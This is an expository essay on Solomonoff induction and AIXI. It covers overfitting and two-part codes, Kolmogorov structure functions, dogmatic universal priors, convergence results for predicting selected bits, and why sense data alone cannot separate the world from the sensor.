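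In another online discussion, a critic argued that Solomonoff induction overfits, meaning that it follows past data so closely, noise included, that it predicts badly. An AIXI with a digital camera considers only hypotheses that reproduce every past image down to the noise in each pixel, although that noise is nearly useless for predicting the next image. The critic compared this to the PNG image format, which preserves every pixel and compresses noisy photographs poorly. JPEG produces far smaller files by discarding some detail, and the critic thought good theories similarly give up some fit for simplicity.

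Someone replied that a program can compress the pattern in the images and list the noise. Such a program is shorter than one that lists both, so the programs with the most weight still contain the pattern. A more detailed pattern takes more bits to describe but shortens the list of errors. Once the remaining errors are truly random, extra detail doesn't make the program any shorter.

The listed noise doesn't spoil AIXI's forecasts either. AIXI averages over many programs that disagree about future noise, so its forecast reflects how often specks occur. Overfitting, by contrast, causes harm when someone draws a single curve through every noisy point and extends it.

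The critic still objected that all scientific theories are strictly false and so fail a test of exact fit, though some are much closer to the truth than others. Under such a test, a theory full of invented detail might beat a good approximation, because it has at least some chance of being exactly right.

The other participant replied that larger errors take more bits to write down. In binary, for example, 3 is 11 and 10 is 1010. Suppose theory A is 100 bits longer than theory B but 5% closer to the true values. Each sample's error then takes $\log_2 1.05$, or about 0.07, fewer bits to write down under A. The two theories are equally probable after about 1,430 samples, and A is a hundred times as probable as B after about 95 more.

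The arithmetic is nearly right. Without the rounding to 0.07, the theories tie after about 1,421 samples if B's errors are 5% larger than A's, and after about 1,351 if A's are 5% smaller than B's. But the formula also assumes, as the example does not mention, that the errors are independent, that their distributions differ only in width, and that they are large compared with the smallest difference the sensor records. A thermometer that reports whole degrees provides almost no evidence for a theory whose typical error is 0.095 degrees over one whose typical error is 0.1. And if B's errors are always the same, a program can specify the correction once, and A's advantage stops growing.

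Sensor noise makes the biggest difference. Suppose the camera's own noise is ten times as large as theory B's typical error. Independent errors combine by their squares, so A's 5% smaller errors reduce the total error by only about 0.05%. A still wins eventually, but it needs about 144,000 samples to catch up with B, a hundred times as many as in the example.

The same participant had another answer to the critic's concern for approximate truth. Someone may care only about a coarse feature of the next picture, such as whether it shows a cat, but a predictor of the full data also predicts any such feature, with error bounds at least as good as those for the full data.

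### Separating structure from noise

A program made of a pattern and a list of deviations is a two-part code. One part describes a model, and the other picks out the actual data from the possibilities that the model leaves open. In the 1970s the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed using such codes to separate structure from noise. His models were finite sets of strings. If a set $A$ contains the data, the length of the two-part code is

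$$K(A) + \log_2 |A|$$

where $K(A)$ is the length of the shortest program that lists the set and $|A|$ is the number of strings in it.

The results of 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads two times out of three can be described by a model, which is a set of strings that includes the data, and the data's position in that set. The set of all 1,000-bit strings is easy to describe, but the position takes 1,000 bits and the model leaves out the coin's bias. The set of strings with the same number of heads takes about ten more bits to describe, but the position takes only about 918. A set that contains only the data needs no bits for the position and makes the total as short as possible, but the model then includes every accident of the tosses. Semenov and colleagues call such a model "too specific". Kolmogorov's solution was to choose the simplest model whose total length is close to the minimum,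 which is known as the minimal sufficient statistic.

In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of astronomical observations, where the laws of gravity are the meaningful part and the particular settings of the observations are accidental. Very simple models miss some of the structure, while the minimal sufficient statistic contains all of it. Each bit added to the model after that only stores one bit of noise, and the total description length stays the same. They proved that, at each level of complexity, the model with the shortest total is the one for which the data are most typical, up to small logarithmic terms. This holds whether or not the true source is among the models, which matters if all available theories are strictly false.

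Two-part codes also weaken the contrast between PNG and JPEG. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, about a statistical method that selects models by code length, notes that one can send only the model. This gives lossy compression from a code that, when sent in full, reproduces the data exactly.

The method can work well. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi took a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white picture of a cross and inverted 377 of its 4,096 pixels. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so they substituted the output length of an ordinary compression program. The noisy picture compressed to 3,178.6 bits. They searched for the picture that gave the shortest two-part code and found one that compressed to 260.4 bits and differed from the clean original in only three pixels. Listing 377 inverted pixels takes about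 1,800 bits, so the cross and the list of errors together take under 2,100 bits, about a third less than the compressed noisy picture. A simpler method, which inverts any pixel that disagrees with at least five of its eight neighbours, left 40 wrong pixels.

A noisy greyscale photograph of a mouse was harder to denoise. The picture with the shortest two-part code had lost some visible structure, and a more complex picture was closer to the original. De Rooij and Vitányi attribute this to weaknesses of their compression program. Solomonoff induction would not have those weaknesses, but it is incomputable.

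The separation also depends on which models one allows. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that two-part codes need a restricted class of models, because without one Kolmogorov's method gives uninformative results for all but exotic strings. For example, the model for the noisy cross could be the set of all pictures made by inverting 377 pixels in any picture that compresses to 260 bits. A short program can list this set, and picking out the noisy cross from it takes about 2,100 bits. The total is about as short as before, but the cross is now encoded in the part meant for noise instead of in the model. De Rooij and Vitányi avoided this by allowing only models built around a single picture.

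Even a good separation of structure from noise does not separate the world from the sensor. A permanent red tint added by a camera is regular, so it counts as structure, while the clicks of a perfectly accurate Geiger counter are largely noise even though they record real radiation.

### When the universal machine is badly chosen

The choice of universal machine also affects the starting odds, by a factor of $2^{1000}$ in private_messaging's complaint. At 0.081 bits of evidence per observed bit, the data cancel that factor after about 12,400 bits. One participant in the thread argued similarly that an agent could overcome such a factor soon after switching on its senses, before it had made any important decisions.

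private_messaging answered that this might be true of an agent that could simulate whole universes and compare them with its camera images. An agent that could not run those simulations would have trouble with the fine details of its theory, and might end up close to a crackpot scientist after all. The calculations in bits do not rule this out. They describe an ideal that takes account of every program, and a physical approximation may never find the longer theory that it ought to prefer.

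For pure prediction, a different machine changes the bounds on error by a constant, which may be large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no comparable protection. Their main construction starts from any computable policy, which is a rule that chooses an action for every possible history. The policy might be the routine of the kitchen robot that never wipes its lens. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Define another environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the robot keeps to the routine, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. For some small number $\varepsilon$, the new prior is

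$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because every environment in the hypothesis class keeps some weight. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

While the robot follows its routine, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to every percept, so the share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ whatever the robot sees. With rewards between 0 and 1, the robot can expect an average future reward of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ if it wipes the lens, since $\nu$ predicts no reward after that. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the robot is 99% sure that wiping the lens would end all reward, and it will never do so as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from the routine.

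This bias is tiny when measured in bits. On the machine that corresponds to the dogmatic prior, a program written for the ordinary machine needs $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ extra bits, which is 7 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. At the 1% error rate used above, a theory that starts 7 bits behind would catch up within a hundred observed bits. Here it never catches up, because the robot does not collect the data that would decide between the theories.

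The same trick works in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that guesses only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the agent maximizes only the next reward, the threat doesn't affect its choices, and AIXI succeeds.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes an agent with a fixed lifetime indifferent among all its actions. The machine reads one extra random bit for each step of that lifetime and uses it to scramble the agent's action before the environment program receives it. Because each step has its own bit, the agent can't learn from past experience what its next action will do. A robot with this prior would expect the same images whether it wiped the lens or not.

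Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. One could instead require a natural machine to have short translations to and from a reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

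More exploration is a partial remedy. In 2013, Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, a variant of AIXI that takes extra actions to gain information. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also only relative to the best BayesExp can do from its current position, so an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap where hardly any reward is left to gain.

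## Proofs about learning a pattern when the other data are arbitrary

If a computable distribution generates the whole stream of data, a pure predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Sense data may only partly meet that condition. For example, a camera might film a street and send a check bit after each picture, set to 1 if the picture's data contain an odd number of 1s. A good predictor should learn to predict the check bits, which a few lines of code can compute from the picture, even if the street follows no law that a computer could reproduce.

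Mathematicians study a simpler stream with the same feature. Each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. In his 2009 list of the theory's open problems, Hutter remarked that any child would soon notice the repetition, but that nobody knew whether Solomonoff induction would learn it.

The standard proof covers this stream if the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin. The mixture includes a predictor that gives each odd bit a probability of one half and gives probability one to each even bit repeating the bit before it. This predictor's loss is exactly one bit per pair, and $M$'s total loss is at most a constant number of bits higher. Any predictor's expected loss on a fair toss is at least one bit, so $M$'s expected total loss on the even bits is at most that constant.

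This reasoning fails when the odd bits are arbitrary, because they might contain enough regularity for $M$ to predict them with a score of 0.9 bits each. After a million pairs, $M$'s score on the odd bits would be 100,000 bits lower than the other predictor's, so its score on the even bits could be 100,000 bits worse without exceeding the limit on its total score.

### Programs that stop printing

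Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found that the answer depends on how one treats programs that print the history so far and then never print again. These programs are the reason why $M$ is only a semimeasure. Solomonoff removed their weight by normalizing the predictions:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Here $x$ is the history and $b$ is the next bit. The plain prediction divides by $M(x)$ instead, which also includes the weight of programs that never print another bit. Suppose the programs that print the history have a total weight of 100 units, with 40 units belonging to those that print a 1 next, 1 unit to those that print a 0, and 59 units to those that never print again. The plain probability of a 1 is 0.40, but the normalized probability is 40/41, or about 0.98.

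Most later researchers kept the plain version because it is technically more convenient, and Lattimore and his co-authors knew of no earlier result about prediction in which the choice mattered. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that $M_{\text{norm}}$ dominates $M$, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $M$ gives it. Normalizing therefore keeps the older guarantees. Predicting with $M_{\text{norm}}$ is also no harder, because a computer can only approximate the predictions of either version.

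For the repeated bits, the choice between plain and normalized probability matters. On some sequences, the plain probability of the correct even bit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often, but the normalized probability converges to 1 whatever the odd bits are.

The proof of the failure begins by constructing a string after which nearly all programs stop. For a chosen number $n$, the construction starts with the empty string and runs a computation that approximates $M$ from below. Whenever the approximate weight of one of the string's two continuations exceeds $2^{-n}$, the construction extends the string by the other bit. Each extension excludes more than $2^{-n}$ of the total weight, so there are fewer than $2^n$ extensions. Once the string stops growing, its two continuations together weigh at most $2^{1-n}$.

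The string itself has much more weight, because a short program can print it. The program contains $n$, follows the procedure just described and prints each bit as the string grows. Its weight is about $2^{-K(n)}$. For $n = 100$, $K(n)$ is at most about 13 bits, ignoring a constant. So only about $2^{-86}$ of the string's weight belongs to programs that print anything more, again ignoring constant factors.

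Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings into one sequence, choosing each to be extreme enough to outweigh the effect of the strings before it. They then double every bit. Adding a fixed header to any program that prints the first $n$ bits of the original sequence and stops turns it into one that prints the doubled sequence up to the middle of the $n$th pair and stops. The header has the same length for every $n$, so programs that stop in the middle of a pair keep a fixed share of the weight, and that share is missing from the plain prediction of the repeated bit.

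The wrong bit gets none of the missing weight, and its probability still tends to zero. The plain probability of the correct even bit stays above some positive constant. Under either version, someone who always bet on the likelier bit would, from some point on, win every bet on the even bits.

AIXI's one-line formula uses plain weights, so a program that stops before the last cycle contributes no reward. This can change AIXI's choice, because a program can stop after one action and continue after another. The choice would stay the same if programs with the same share of the weight stopped after every action.

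### Why the normalized version learns the pattern

The positive result covers any rule that uses the history to either predict the next bit or abstain, provided it meets two conditions. A computer must be able to evaluate the rule on every history, and all the rule's predictions about the actual sequence must be correct. For the repeated bits, the rule abstains at odd positions and predicts a repeat of the previous bit at even ones. The theorem doesn't cover the bits on which the rule abstains.

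The proof concerns programs that print the true history and then break the pattern. A computer can run the rule alongside any program and cut off the program's output at the first bit that contradicts the rule. This turns each pattern-breaking program into one that prints a single finite string and halts.

Programs that end at exactly the right place have little weight. The programs that print a string $x$ and then halt weigh about $2^{-K(x)}$ in total, whereas $M(x)$ also counts every program that prints $x$ and continues. A program that halts also has to encode where to stop. Flipping the last bit of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant. The normalized probability of the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times

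$$\frac{2^{-K(x)}}{M(x)}$$

where $x$ is now the true history up to and including the bit in question. In 2010, Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky showed that this ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence. For the camera, this means that the street does no lasting harm. The error on the check bits goes to zero whatever happens in the street.

A second theorem in the 2011 paper holds even if the rule gives an answer only on histories that occur. Lattimore and his co-authors suspect that convergence fails for rules that may run forever instead of abstaining, but have no proof.

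The four mathematicians never published their proof about the ratio. In *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, Andreev and Kumok (2014) thank Miller for a copy. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) say they could not find a public version, and they give this as the reason nobody had worked out how fast the errors shrink.

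Bauwens and Kuznetsov also point out that Lattimore and his co-authors define $M$ by a universal machine, while they themselves allow any maximal semimeasure. A maximal semimeasure is one that a computer can approximate from below and that gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other such semimeasure gives it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the plain version fails on the repeated bits for some but not all of these semimeasures. Their theorems about selected bits use normalized predictions and hold for every maximal semimeasure.

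### A game on the tree of histories

Bauwens and Kuznetsov measure the speed of learning with a game that Andreev and Kumok devised for a related question. The board is the tree of all possible histories, where each history branches into its two continuations. Bob has one litre of water, which he pours in at the root and directs down the branches, holding back as much as he likes. Alice has one kilogram of weights to place on the branching points. They take turns, and neither can undo a move. Alice wins if the ratios of her weight to Bob's water along some path add up to more than an agreed limit.

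Alice's weight at a point represents the probability that the data reach that history and then break the pattern. Bob's water represents the probability a predictor gives to that history. Alice's weight divided by Bob's water is the predictor's error at that point.

If Alice had to place all her weights at once, Bob could keep every path's total at or below 1 by dividing the water at each branching in proportion to the weights further down. Alice can do better by holding some weight back, as an example from Andreev and Kumok shows. She puts 1/4 on history 0 and 1/4 on history 00, which leaves her 1/2. Bob then has three options:

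- He sends less than half the water to 0. The ratios at 0 and 00 then already add up to more than 1.
- He sends more than half to 0. Less than half is left for history 1, so Alice puts her remaining 1/2 there and gets a ratio above 1.
- He sends exactly half to 0 and has to pass all of it on to 00. Alice puts her remaining 1/2 on 01, where Bob can supply at most 1/2, for a ratio of at least 1. Her weight on 0 adds at least another 1/4.

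Alice can exceed any limit by nesting such threats in taller trees, but the trees have to grow quickly. In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's version, a total of $s$ requires histories of roughly $s \cdot 2^{4s}$ bits, so with histories of $N$ bits Alice can reach a total proportional to $\log N$.

Bob can win if the players add up the squares of the ratios instead. For each whole number $i$, he allows fewer than $i(i+1)2^i$ points on a path to have a ratio above $2^{-i}$. When a path reaches that number, he pours just enough extra water down it to bring one of those ratios back to $2^{-i}$. This water reduces the ratio at all of those points at once, and Alice has only one kilogram to spread over them, so Bob needs at most $1/(i(i+1))$ of a litre to enforce the limit for $i$. Over all $i$, these fractions add up to one litre. With a small adjustment for ratios above 1, the squares on any path add up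 to at most 268.

This applies to Solomonoff induction if Alice ignores Bob and computes better and better approximations of $M$, so that her weights are the probabilities that $M$ gives to breaking the pattern. Bob's strategy is computable, so a computer can approximate his final distribution of water from below, and that distribution is part of $M$'s mixture. If a program of $k$ bits can check whether a history fits the pattern, Bob's distribution has a share of roughly $2^{-k}$ of the mixture. $M$'s errors are therefore at most about $2^k$ times Bob's ratios. If Bob instead computes the approximations of $M$ and Alice plays her winning strategy, the same reasoning shows that $M$'s errors must have a large total.

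### How fast the errors shrink

Bauwens and Kuznetsov thus prove that the sum of the squared errors on the patterned bits is finite. The errors must therefore converge to zero, which confirms the 2011 convergence result without relying on the unpublished proof, at least for rules that a computer can evaluate on every history. The number of wrong guesses is also finite, since each one has an error of at least 1/2 and so adds at least 1/4 to the sum.

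The sum of the errors themselves has no fixed bound. For some computable pattern there are arbitrarily long histories on which it reaches at least a constant times

$$\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2}$$

where $N$ is the length of the history. It can never grow much faster than $(\log N)^2$. Lattimore and his co-authors had hoped for a bound proportional to the complexity of the rule, like the one for sequences that are computable as a whole, and this result rules that out.

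Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on behave similarly. Their sum is about 14 after a million steps and 28 after a trillion, and it grows without limit, but the sum of their squares never exceeds 1.65.

The bound on the squares is finite but extremely large. The table gives its size for a rule of 100 bits, ignoring the unknown constants in the last two rows.

| What the $k$-bit rule describes | Bound on the sum of squared errors | For $k = 100$ |
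|---|---|---|
| The distribution of the whole stream | $\tfrac{1}{2}\,k \ln 2$ | 35 |
| A label for each input, with limited running time | $k^3 \log^4 k$ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Any pattern in selected bits | $k^4\, 4^k$ | 2 × 10⁶⁸ |

For patterns in general, the theorem guarantees that learning happens eventually but gives no useful estimate of when. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential bound can be improved to a polynomial one.

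The middle row is about classification, where the stream alternates between arbitrary inputs and labels that a fixed rule computes from them. The camera's pictures and check bits form such a stream. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's example is a rule that separates black-and-white films from colour films. The rule should be fairly easy to learn, but any realistic distribution over film files may be very complex. The bound in the convergence theorem depends on the complexity of the rule and the distribution together, so a bound that depends on the rule alone is useful even if the whole world is computable.

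To get this bound, Bob plays against all rules of fewer than $k$ bits at once. At each label he favours the value that most of the remaining rules predict. Whenever that value is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, so with 1,024 rules the majority can be wrong at most ten times. This majority vote works because classification rules all predict at the same positions, whereas with patterns in general, one rule may predict where another abstains. The limit on running time lets Bob list the rules, since he can assign a default answer to any program that exceeds it.

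The sum of the unsquared errors has no fixed bound even in classification with the simplest possible rule, under which every label is 0.

### Inputs that the predictor does not have to predict

The sum becomes finite again if the predictor is given the arbitrary inputs and predicts only the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the total error for a rule of $k$ bits is then at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant. For a rule of 100 bits, $k \ln 2$ is about 69. The usual proof works because the predictor doesn't have to assign probabilities to the inputs.

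AIXI's prior is of this type, but it is conditioned on the agent's own actions. If the agent's only percept is a lamp that follows a switch, the small bound holds for AIXI's prior, however erratically the agent presses the switch. The street example is different because the pictures are percepts, which AIXI has to predict along with the check bits.

*Subsequence Induction (draft)*, a forum post, suggests changing the method instead, so that a program can predict some bits and skip the others. On the skipped bits, the method treats the program as if it had assigned the same probability as the method as a whole. A program that predicts the check bits would therefore not be penalized for ignoring the street. The draft postpones its proof and says the algorithm works only in a very limited domain.

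### Patterns with exceptions

All the theorems about selected bits require the rule to be correct every time it makes a prediction. Data with a systematic error can satisfy this condition, because the rule can include the error.

A finite number of random errors doesn't prevent convergence either, because a longer rule can list them, but the added length makes the general bound much worse. Identifying one exception among the first million bits adds about 20 bits to the rule, which multiplies the bound on the squared errors by about a trillion. In a comparison of code lengths, the same exception would add only 20 bits.

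But if a sensor keeps inverting 1% of the check bits at random, no computable rule predicts all of them correctly, so the theorems do not apply. The convergence theorem still applies if the pictures come from a computable distribution. If the pictures are arbitrary too, we have only the limit on $M$'s total score, which does not separate losses on the pictures from losses on the check bits. Lattimore and his co-authors listed patterns with random errors as an open problem and thought that solving it would probably require a different approach. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorems also cover only deterministic rules.

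Errors in the pictures cause the same difficulty. If interference flips one bit of a picture after the camera has computed the check bit, the check bit no longer matches the picture. Engineers add check bits to detect this kind of error, but the theorems' guarantee that $M_{\text{norm}}$ will learn the check bits holds only if such mismatches eventually stop or follow a computable rule.

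## Why the data alone cannot separate the world from the sensor

When a check bit doesn't match its picture, an engineer knows there is an error but not whether it is in the picture or the bit. The hidden-bit example is a simpler case of the same problem. A sensor with a 10% error rate reported a bit that never changed, and after the readings 1, 1, 0, 1 the agent was almost 99% sure that the third reading was wrong. It could be this confident only because it already knew that the sensor was usually right.

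Suppose it does not know this, and considers two accounts of its readings. In account A, the bit is 1 and the sensor is right 90% of the time. In account B, the bit is 0 and the sensor is wrong 90% of the time. Both accounts give a reading of 1 a probability of 0.9 at every step, so a sequence with $k$ ones and $n-k$ zeros has the same probability under both:

$$P(x \mid A) = P(x \mid B) = 0.9^{k} \times 0.1^{\,n-k}$$

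Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. For A and B, that ratio is 1 for every sequence of readings, so the odds after a billion readings are still the prior odds.

Only the third reading was an error under A, while all the others were errors under B. The data underdetermine the choice between the two accounts, because both give the same probabilities to every possible percept. If A and B are the only candidates and the agent starts out 70% confident in A, it will therefore always be 70% confident that the third reading was the wrong one.

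Statisticians meet this problem whenever a model has hidden categories. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that renaming the categories doesn't change the distribution of the observations, so a model with ten hidden categories has 3,628,800 equivalent versions.

Besides renaming, a sensor's unknown error rates can also make the data ambiguous. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) considers a medical test of unknown accuracy, in effect a sensor for disease. The share of positive results depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it and how often it gives a false alarm. One test in one population therefore gives only one measured number for three unknowns. If 15 of 50 subjects test positive, perhaps 30% are ill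 and the test is perfect. Perhaps 10% are ill, and the test detects 90% of them and gives a false alarm for 23% of the healthy. Or perhaps nobody is ill, and the test gives a false alarm for 30% of subjects.

### One environment with two descriptions

Because accounts A and B give every percept the same probability, they are one environment in AIXI's hypothesis class. Many programs contribute to that environment's weight. Some contain a variable and a subroutine that a programmer might call "bit" and "sensor", and others print a 1 nine times out of ten. AIXI's formula treats them all alike, and "error" is only a label that a human reader puts on part of a program.

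Since A and B predict the same percepts, including rewards, after every action, the same actions are best under both, and the ambiguity does not lower AIXI's expected reward. But someone who wants to know whether the bit is really 1 cannot find out from the percepts alone.

One can divide any environment into a world and a sensor in at least two trivial ways. In one, the percepts themselves are the world, and a perfect sensor copies them. In the other, the world is blank and the sensor generates every percept. Choosing a useful division requires some further principle.

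### A program for the universe and a program for the observer

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, proposes one. He describes a theory as a pair of programs. The first, $q$, generates the whole universe as one long string $u$, which he compares to the data file of a high-resolution 3D film that runs from the big bang to the end of time. The second, $s$, takes that string and extracts the data $o$ that a particular observer receives, such as the recording of a video camera somewhere inside the universe:

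$$U(q) = u, \qquad U(s, u) = o$$

The observer program contains the camera's position, orientation and perceptual abilities, so a tinted lens would be part of it. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's data so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length, $\ell(q) + \ell(s)$.

The length of $s$ also counts because a short $q$ can generate a universe that contains every finite record. For example, joining the natural numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) gives a single string that contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe, if that record is finite. A very short program prints this string, so if only the length of $q$ counted, that program would rank above any physical theory. But the string alone gives no forecast, because whatever the observer has seen so far occurs in it infinitely often, followed by every possible continuation.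 To get a forecast, $s$ must specify the right occurrence, and writing down its position takes about as many bits as writing down the record itself.

In a universe governed by ordinary physical laws, specifying the observer's location takes few bits. Hutter estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits for the Earth among the planets, and 33 bits for one person among seven billion.

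He applies the same accounting to the dispute between Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy. The Sun-centred model has a simpler universe program, but its observer program has to convert the planets' positions into what an astronomer on Earth would see. If both models fitted the astronomical tables of 1600 perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if it saved more bits in $q$ than the conversion added to $s$.

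Neither model fit perfectly. For approximate theories, Hutter adds a table $b$ of the bits that the two programs get wrong, and minimizes $\ell(q) + \ell(b) + \ell(s)$. The table lists mismatches whatever their cause, so a planet that strays from its predicted path and an astronomer who misreads his instrument both add entries to it.

For probabilistic theories, he replaces the first program with a distribution $Q$ over universes and the second with a distribution $S$ over observations, given a universe. The probability of the data is

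$$P(o) = \sum_u S(o \mid u)\, Q(u)$$

and the quantity to minimize is $\ell(Q) + \ell(S) + |\log_2 P(o)|$. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for a hidden process and its sensor, with the universe as the hidden history. The logarithm takes the place of the error table. It counts the total cost of chance, so quantum noise in the world and static in the camera end up in the same number.

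### Does the shortest pair divide in the right place?

Hutter says his method separates objective knowledge, in $q$, from subjective knowledge, in $s$. He adds that one might try to argue that a non-trivial $q$ in the best pair is evidence for an objective reality.

One of his own arguments weakens this claim. In any good pair of programs, we can replace the universe program with a fixed one that runs every possible program in turn, and move the old $q$ into the observer program as an instruction for finding the right universe. The new pair makes the same predictions and is longer by only a constant, but all of physics has moved from the objective part to the subjective part. The reverse move also adds only a constant to the length. We can merge both programs into a single "universe" that consists of the camera's recording, which the observer program simply copies.

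A short total length is therefore evidence for a theory as a whole, but it doesn't establish where the world ends and the sensor begins. Some divisions are shorter than others, but the differences may be small and depend on the universal machine. Suppose that in account A the universe program prints 1s and the observer program adds noise, while in account B the universe program prints 0s and the observer program inverts them as well as adding noise. If the inversion takes 5 bits, A starts out 32 times as probable as B, and no amount of data changes that ratio. An agent whose sensor really is wired backwards favors the wrong account by the same 32 to 1.

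Researchers also disagree about what the observer program should output. For Hutter, it can output the camera's data or, for a human being, the signals in the sensory nerves. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, objects that damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. He argues that any data stream in the brain could count as one part of the brain observing another. He therefore has the observer program output the state of the whole brain, including any damaged cortex.

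### Adding sensors with independent faults

In practice, people check a doubtful instrument against another one, but comparing two sensors is not enough to determine how accurate either is. Suppose the hidden bit now changes at random from step to step, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and two sensors with independent errors agree 74% of the time. The first might be right 90% of the time and the second 80%, so that both are right on 72% of steps and both are wrong on 2%. They would also agree 74% of the time if the first were always right and the second were right on 74% of steps.

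Three yes-or-no sensors with independent errors are enough to determine all the error rates for a hidden bit, except in some special cases, though not which of the bit's two values is which. This follows from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal that Allman and colleagues build on. Lewis and Torgerson also arrive at three by counting. Three tests on one population have seven unknowns, the prevalence and two error rates for each test. The results fall into eight patterns, which give seven independent counts because the total number of subjects is fixed. Two tests on two populations with different prevalences also work, with six unknowns and six independent counts.

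Now let the third sensor be one that somebody has wired backwards, so that it is right only 10% of the time. The agent sees only how often each pair of sensors agrees:

| Sensors | Share of steps on which they agree | Twice that share, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 18% | −0.64 |
| 2 and 3 | 26% | −0.48 |

Let $v$ be twice the share of steps on which a sensor is right, minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect sensor, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a sensor that is always wrong. If two sensors make independent errors, the number in the last column is the product of their values of $v$. The agent can therefore find the first sensor's value from the three products:

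$$v_1^2 = \frac{(v_1 v_2)(v_1 v_3)}{v_2 v_3} = \frac{0.48 \times (-0.64)}{-0.48} = 0.64$$

So $v_1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the sensors are right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, which are the true rates. If it is −0.8, they are right 10%, 20% and 90% of the time. When the readings are 1, 1, 0, the first solution gives odds of 324 to 1 that the bit is 1 and the third sensor is wrong. The second gives the same odds that the bit is 0 and the first two sensors are wrong.

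Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, call this an inherent ambiguity of sign. Their sensors are programs that sort data into two classes, and they resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most of them are better than chance. With that assumption, the agent can identify the inverted sensor without seeing the bit. After 10,000 steps, the agreement rates would typically be within half a percentage point of their true values.

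The method works only if the hidden bit varies. In the original example it never did. Three sensors pointed at a constant bit behave like three unrelated biased coins, so there is no pattern of agreement from which to work out their error rates.

AIXI could find the pattern itself, because the pattern is in its percepts. Predicting the three readings jointly saves about 0.54 bits per step over predicting them separately, so a program that is 1,000 bits longer makes up for its extra length after about 1,900 steps. That program need not contain a hidden bit. A table with the probabilities of the eight possible combinations of readings predicts just as well, and it needs seven numbers, as many as a program with a hidden bit. With 20 sensors, however, the table would need 1,048,575 numbers and the hidden-bit program only 41. Over a million steps, each number is worth specifying to about 10 bits,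 so the table takes about 10 million bits and the hidden-bit program's numbers about 410, which means that short programs will almost certainly compute something that works like the hidden bit.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions using different hidden variables. They split the observations into two parts and require each agent's variable to account for everything the parts have in common. They prove that the first agent is guaranteed to be able to translate the second agent's variable into its own if and only if it could also work out its own variable from either part alone. The condition is necessary because the second agent might use one of the parts as its hidden variable. In their standard example, a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be worked out from any large chunk of the gas and explains whatever distant chunks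 have in common.

A single sensor that is right 90% of the time does not reveal the hidden bit, so the three sensors fail this condition. Two banks of 101 sensors, each right 80% of the time, come very close to meeting it, because the majority in either bank is wrong less than once in a billion steps. Any agent that can explain why the banks agree must have a hidden variable in its model that almost completely determines the bit. The two agents could still label that variable's values differently, with one using 0 where the other uses 1.

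### Faults that sensors share

Comparing sensors becomes less informative if their faults are related. Lewis and Torgerson warn that two medical tests based on the same biology may fail on the same patients. A model can include a term for this dependence, but the term is another unknown, and estimating it requires more data.

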